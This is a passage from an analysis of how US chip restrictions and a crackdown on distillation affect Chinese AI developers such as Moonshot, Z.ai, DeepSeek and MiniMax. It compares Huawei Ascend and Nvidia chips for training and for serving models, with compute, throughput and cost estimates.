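Moonshot AI, which rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers, is among the most exposed. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If it loses all its overseas compute, Moonshot expects major releases to be 12 months or more apart, up from six, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. A person familiar with its operations thought K4 might not appear until around mid-2027, and said computing power available in China could not make up the shortfall.

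A repeat of K3 would not need many chips. Cunningham estimates that the final run took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming K3 used as much training data as LongCat, since Moonshot hasn't disclosed the amount. About 27,000 950DTs could do that in 90 days, a twelfth of the number that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. But DeepSeek alone wants half of that year's 950DTs, and new orders face long waits. Moonshot also needs chips for experiments, its software would have to run on Ascends, and K4 will presumably be larger than K3.

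Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training. The 12-month interval is a forecast for a complete loss of access, but the new rule allows smaller rentals and case-by-case licences.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It instead released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. One of Reuters' sources said the new compute restrictions could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

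The rule can't have caused much of the delay so far, because the model was already due when the rule took effect and existing rentals have a grace period. Reuters' source blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation.

### Distillation and compute

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Anthropic and OpenAI have since become better at blocking the practice. According to Reuters, Moonshot has turned to models from Google and Meta. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and attributes it to changes in the model's architecture.

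Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that blocking distillation quickly slows post-training, and therefore the updates that developers release between flagship models. Losing compute, he said, has more effect on the long pretraining runs behind the flagships. If he is right, late or weak updates in the coming months will be poor evidence of the chip rule's effect, which will show mainly in the flagships due in 2027.

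Compute and answers from another company's model are partly interchangeable. Good answers save a developer some of the compute it would need to produce and check its own training examples. A developer that loses access to those answers and some of its compute at the same time therefore has less compute and needs more of it to make training examples.

### Why models trail by months and chips by years

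Huawei's best chip is about four years behind Nvidia's, but the best Chinese models are much closer to the best American ones. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models in 2026 depend on when they were made. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the company's own figures put the model ahead of Claude Fable 5, then one of the strongest American models, on 12 of 35 benchmarks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described Kimi K3's performance as near the frontier. Newer American models then came out. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*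 cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind. It also reports that the lag could now reach nine months.

By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, and China's best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Some of that difference comes from a recent change in the index that counted against Chinese models. Before Fable 5.2 was released, Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Six to nine months seems a reasonable estimate of China's lag at the end of 2026.

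The lag in chips is for a single chip, and a developer can use more of them. A better comparison is between the amounts of compute that went into the models. Against Nesov's 1.3 × 10²⁷ for the American frontier, Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3 is about 54 times smaller. It is close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model. At fivefold growth a year, a 54-fold difference corresponds to two and a half years, while a lag of seven months corresponds to a factor of only 2.6:

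5^(7/12) ≈ 2.6

On these figures, Moonshot had to make up a factor of about 20 by other means. The number is very rough, since the amount of K3's training data is a guess, the American figure is inferred from hardware, and neither estimate includes all the post-training. But the estimates would have to be very wrong for the gap to disappear.

#### Efficiency

K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, or one in 27. Nesov assumes the largest American model of 2026 uses one in eight, and estimates that going from one in eight to one in 30 makes the same compute about twice as effective. On that estimate, sparsity accounts for a factor of two out of the 20. Nesov thinks Chinese developers choose such sparse models because they lack the compute for more active parameters, which would give better results at the same total size.

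The causes of the rest of the efficiency gain are less clear. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted in The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, credits a small, very talented team that did strong research on architecture, data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Developers who follow the leader also know that a given level of performance is possible, and can skip some dead ends. But American companies can adopt published Chinese methods too, so efficiency narrows the gap most while the methods are new.

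#### Imported and rented chips

Most of the computing power behind Chinese models comes from foreign chips. Imported, smuggled and rented chips make up about two thirds of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate. Cunningham finds that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs. Blablová and Rahman expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for several years.

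The 26-fold gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to the models Chinese companies have released so far. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. That sevenfold gap excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

#### Distillation

Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributed. American developers have reason to overstate its role because they want protection for their models, while Chinese developers have reason to understate it because they want credit for their research. The present crackdown is the best test available. If updates to Chinese models fall further behind in the next few months while their makers still have most of their chips, distillation mattered a great deal.

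#### Concentration

A country's total compute doesn't limit a single training run unless the run is very large. In FP8 at 35% utilization, 4,000 H100e could perform K3's estimated 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. At a third of that utilization, 12,000 would be enough. Several Chinese companies can gather that many. They can put a large share of their chips into one model, leaving less for experiments and for serving users. OpenAI, by comparison, used about half of its 2025 compute to serve its products.

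This works less well as runs grow. The 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate could in principle support 17 simultaneous runs of 10²⁷ operations, but they are spread across many companies and sites, and most are in use for other work. Nesov expects the largest run of 2028 to take 2 × 10²⁸ operations. Finishing it in 100 days at the same utilization would require 3.3 million H100e, more than all the computing power Chinese companies can use today and over three times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2028 with Chinese memory.

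## What the gaps mean for running AI models

Running a model for users is much easier to divide among chips than training it. The chips in a training run must keep exchanging results, but users' questions are independent, so a company can answer them on separate groups of chips. It can also use weaker chips if it has enough of them.

### Prefill and decode

In prefill, the stage that processes the prompt, the chips read each weight from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens, so their arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs.

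Each token takes about two operations per active parameter. MiniMax's M4, released in December 2026, uses 66 billion of its 2.74 trillion parameters for each token, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*. For a prompt of 98,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, M4 needs:

2 × 66 billion × 98,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations

At peak 4-bit speed, a single Ascend 950PR or 950DT would take 6.5 seconds to process a long prompt, and an Nvidia B300 would take about one second. These times exclude attention, the step that compares tokens with one another. Operators can shorten the wait by splitting the prompt among several chips.

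In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chips read the active weights again for each token. They also read the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation. For a single request, the chips perform only two operations on each weight they read, so memory bandwidth limits how fast the model generates tokens.

### Tokens per second on three chips

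Suppose M4's weights are 4-bit numbers, which take up half a byte each. The 66 billion active weights then occupy 33 gigabytes. If one chip could hold the whole model and worked on one request at a time, its speed could not exceed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

For the 950DT, that is 4 terabytes ÷ 33 gigabytes, or about 121 tokens a second. The table gives the limits for all three chips:

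| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 1.6 | 4 | 8 |
| Maximum tokens a second for a single request | 48 | 121 | 242 |
| Chips needed to hold all the weights | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| Chips needed to give every user 100 tokens a second | 86 | 35 | 18 |
| Simultaneous requests at which arithmetic becomes the limit | 13,000 | 5,200 | 17,500 |

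In practice, operators process many requests in a batch, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. Different requests use different experts, and a large batch uses nearly all of them, so the chips must read all 2.74 trillion weights, or 1.37 terabytes, at every step. To give each user 100 tokens a second, they must do this in 10 milliseconds. A 950DT can read 40 gigabytes in that time, so the operator needs 35 of them.

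Huawei's large scale-up domains suit running mixture-of-experts models. Epoch AI explains that when the experts are spread over more chips, each chip holds and runs fewer of them. The messages between chips are also very small, so the lower bandwidth of Huawei's links matters less.

The last row of the table shows when Nvidia's faster arithmetic starts to matter. Each request adds 132 billion operations to a step, while the amount of weight data stays the same. The B300 stays twice as fast as the 950DT up to about 5,200 requests in a batch, and its lead grows to 6.75 times at about 17,500. Large services can reach that size. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) describes batches of up to 21,504 requests in tests of DeepSeek's V4 model on Nvidia's GB300 racks. But each request has its own key-value cache, so long conversations keep decode closer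 to the bandwidth limit.

MiniMax's technical report says M4 produced 1,589 tokens a second per 950DT while giving each user 100 tokens a second. Batching raised throughput to 13 times the single-request limit, but this still used only about 210 trillion operations a second, a tenth of the chip's 4-bit peak.

### Many small groups of chips

DeepSeek's serving software, DeepInfer, needs at least 128 chips to run efficiently, half for prefill and half for decode, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*. Huawei's expected 2026 output of 320,000 950DTs would be enough for 2,500 such groups, which could be in different cities and belong to different companies. If one group failed, the others would keep running, whereas a failed chip can stop an entire training run.

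Even very old chips can run a good model. *Lawyer's $9,450 private AI server of 12 used Nvidia V100s* (Downing, 2026) describes a home-built machine with chips from 2017 that runs DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a lighter version of V4, at up to 184 tokens a second, which is fast enough for one person. But small installations are rarely cheap per answer, because a single company usually has too few users to fill large batches, as DeepSeek can. *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (Downing, 2026) reports that a company spent $13,200 a month on rented chips and could not beat DeepSeek's list price.

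The number of AI requests a country can serve depends mainly on how many chips it has. The sophistication of those chips affects what each answer costs, how fast it arrives and how much electricity it uses.

DeepSeek's revenue figures give a rough measure of how much less a Chinese chip earns than an Nvidia one. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, a 950DT serving V4.1 Flash earns 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. In October, DeepSeek reported $38 an hour per chip from tests on Nvidia hardware. That is about 2.2 times as much, close to the twofold gap in memory bandwidth and far below the gap in arithmetic performance. The two figures are more than a month apart and may reflect different traffic, so the match with bandwidth could be partly luck.

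A 950DT now costs about as much as Nvidia's B200, so Huawei's customers pay roughly twice as much for hardware per answer. The chip may still be worth buying, because a 950DT running around the clock would earn back its $37,300 price in about three months, not counting electricity and other costs.

The extra electricity is modest. Shan and colleagues allow 2.17 kilowatts for each B200, including the data centre's overheads, while Huawei's CloudMatrix draws about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. If 950DT systems draw the same amount per chip, producing an answer on a 950DT takes about 1.5 times as much electricity as on a B200.

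### DeepSeek V4 on Ascend chips

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and has served part of its official traffic on Huawei hardware since the first day. Shan and colleagues call V4 the first major open model with full support for Ascend chips at launch. Only Nvidia's software had worked on the first day for DeepSeek's previous generation, V3 and R1. This time Huawei's did too, while AMD's best chip at first managed one or two tokens a second per user. (AMD improved that more than a hundredfold within a month.)

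Huawei's engineers got this performance partly by having the chip do several things at once. While some of its cores multiply matrices, others handle smaller calculations, and a separate unit exchanges data with other chips. A small processor beside the main cores plans how to divide the attention work, so the chip doesn't have to wait for instructions from the server.

By December, DeepSeek was running V4.1 Flash on 950DTs for large numbers of users. Chi and Xu report that, with prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user then received 138 tokens a second. These are DeepSeek's own figures for its lighter model, but they show that Ascend chips can run a commercial service at a good speed.

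The remaining problem is getting enough chips. Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud offered V4 within hours of its release. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others led Huawei to expect 60% more revenue from AI chips than in 2025, and that the 750,000 950PR chips it planned would not meet demand. By December, some buyers of new Ascend chips had to wait until the second half of 2027.

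### What MiniMax's 55-fold figure measures

Software that needs less computing power per answer has the same effect as extra chips. MiniMax's founder claimed a 55-fold gain for M4, but the gain is relative to an earlier state of the company's own system and isn't a comparison of Huawei's chips with Nvidia's. Chi and Xu don't break down the number.

The company's more specific figures are smaller. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) lists the gains from M4's new attention method over the previous version:

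- The key-value cache takes a quarter of the memory.
- Prefill is 4.48 times as fast.
- Decode is eight times as fast.

MiniMax also moves most of the cache from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to solid-state drives, which are cheap and plentiful. This may explain part of the difference between these figures and 55.

Gains like these depend on the length of the text. MiniMax said that with a million tokens of context, its previous model, M3, was nine times as fast as M2 in prefill and 15 times as fast in decode. Attention accounts for most of the work in a text that long, but little of it in a short chat. If attention takes 95% of the time for the long text and 10% for the short chat, making it 20 times faster would speed up the long job about tenfold and the short one by about 10%.

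MiniMax also reported that M4 on a 950DT delivers three times the throughput of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300. The test is a poor comparison of the chips because they were running different models. A GB300 has twice the memory bandwidth of a 950DT, so it could probably run M4 at least twice as fast.

The quality of the answers matters too. Vals AI, an independent testing company, ranked MiniMax's M4 model 15th of 45 systems, according to ABC Color's *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA, diseñada para aprovechar los chips* (2026). MiniMax says the model is well behind the best ones outside China.

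### What a shortage would limit

#### Users

Ordinary chatbot users need the least computing power. By the official count, China had more than 700 million users of generative AI in the first half of 2026, but many of them ask only a few short questions a day. ChinaTalk assumes that 300 million casual users each use about 1,000 tokens a day and estimates that they need only 1,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) in total. That looks too low, because at the rate ChinaTalk uses for business customers, 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, they would need about 15,600. This is still under 7% of its estimate for all inference in China.

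Business customers use far more computing power than casual users. ChinaTalk estimates that they use the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips, more than any other category. A company that uses a trillion tokens a year uses the same number of tokens as 2.7 million casual users combined.

A chip shortage is therefore unlikely to cut many people off from chatbots. Providers would more likely raise prices, limit heavy users or offer smaller models. The shortage also does not yet seem to affect companies that build AI into their products. One founder told AFP that the new American restrictions had hardly affected these companies because few train their own models (The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*).

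#### Agents and AI research

Agents, which are programs in which a model works through a long task on its own, put a much heavier load on the chips. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second all day produces 8.6 million tokens, the same number as 8,600 casual users. If all of M4's 1,589 tokens a second were output tokens, one 950DT could run about 16 such agents at once. Huawei's entire 2026 production of 950DTs could run about 5 million agents, or one for every 140 of China's AI users.

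AI developers also use agents to write code and run experiments in their own research. On the same assumptions, a laboratory would need only about 3,100 950DTs to run 50,000 agents. A large Chinese developer could run that many today, at least with a model like M4. A larger, stronger model would need more chips per agent, and the agents' experiments would need additional computing power.

#### Reinforcement learning

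In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, which can take a large share of the computation. MiniMax plans to raise reinforcement learning to 50% of its computing power, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru (*Китайская MiniMax выпустила ИИ-модель M4 на 2,74 трлн параметров*, 2026). A shortage of inference capacity would therefore slow the training of better models as well as the use of existing ones.

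In reinforcement learning, developers can generate the model's attempts on weaker chips and send the results to a better cluster for the weight updates. DeepSeek records every token as the model writes it, so an interrupted attempt can resume where it stopped, which makes it easier to use chips that are free only part of the time. Software is still an obstacle on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek wants repeated calculations to give exactly the same result, because this keeps reinforcement learning stable. When it first released DeepInfer in October, the functions that guarantee this worked only on Nvidia chips.

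#### Sales abroad

Chips that serve foreign customers are unavailable to Chinese ones. Huawei is already limiting its expansion abroad for this reason, and Chinese cloud companies must also choose which customers to serve. MiniMax charges foreign customers $3.10 per million output tokens for M4, 69% less than OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Robert Lea, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst. A low price attracts customers, but MiniMax needs chips to serve them. Chinese companies could rent data centres abroad instead, but large rentals now need an American licence.

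Chinese models can still spread without Chinese chips. MiniMax plans to publish M4's weights, so foreign companies could run it on their own Nvidia chips. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from Ornn, a company that tracks computing prices, finds that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. It also argues that demand for open-weight models keeps older Nvidia chips profitable. A chip shortage would therefore hurt China's sales of cloud services more than the popularity of its models, and the foreign companies running those models would get the revenue.

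### Compared with American laboratories

OpenAI used half of its computing power to serve users in 2025. If that share held at the end of the year, it came to roughly 870,000 H100e, about twice the 431,000 that ChinaTalk estimates all of China needed for the same purpose.

American capacity is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing power rose from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100e during 2025. That increase of 1.3 million is about one and a half times Huawei's expected production in 2026. Forecasts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's electricity capacity suggest that their computing power will grow about fourfold again in 2026.

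These comparisons use arithmetic speed, so they somewhat exaggerate China's disadvantage in decode, where Huawei's chips are closer to Nvidia's.

### Can efficiency keep up with demand?

ChinaTalk concludes that China may have ample computing power for inference but too little for training. That was a reasonable reading, since it estimates that inference requires 431,000 H100e, only about a quarter of the 1.8 million it counts inside the country. But it also reports that the world's use of tokens is growing about fivefold a year. If China's use grew as fast and efficiency stayed the same, inference would require 2.2 million H100e within a year. Rising demand for inference probably helps explain the long waits for Ascends.

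The efficiency gain that China needs is:

growth in token use ÷ growth in computing power

China's official total for AI computing power rose by 146% in the year to September 2026, to about 2.5 times its earlier level. If token use grew fivefold over the same period, each unit of computing power would have to produce about twice as many tokens as a year before, or about four times as many if token use grew tenfold.

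Doubling efficiency in a year looks achievable. DeepSeek's V4 design cuts the key-value cache to a fiftieth of its former size at a million tokens of context. Better software alone raised a B200's output on V4 by about 1.7 times in the six weeks after the model's release, although early gains on a new model are the easiest. Smaller improvements add to these. In DeepInfer, a small model guesses the next five tokens, and the main model checks the most likely guesses together instead of generating each token separately. Predicting which guesses are worth checking raises performance by another 4% to 7%.

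The B200 result also shows why such savings do little to close the gap with the United States. American companies can use the same methods, and some of those methods help Nvidia's chips more than Huawei's. When a model reads less data from memory for each operation, its speed depends more on arithmetic, and the B300's advantage over the 950DT grows from two times towards 6.75 times. Huawei still benefits, because such a model also needs less HBM and runs better on the more plentiful 950PR.

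Lower costs can also increase demand, since a company that pays less per token can afford to run more agents. Lea expects American models to extend their lead in 2027. He also thinks the chip shortage could force smaller Chinese developers such as MiniMax out of the competition, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *MiniMax发布新模型M4 股价大涨超35%*.
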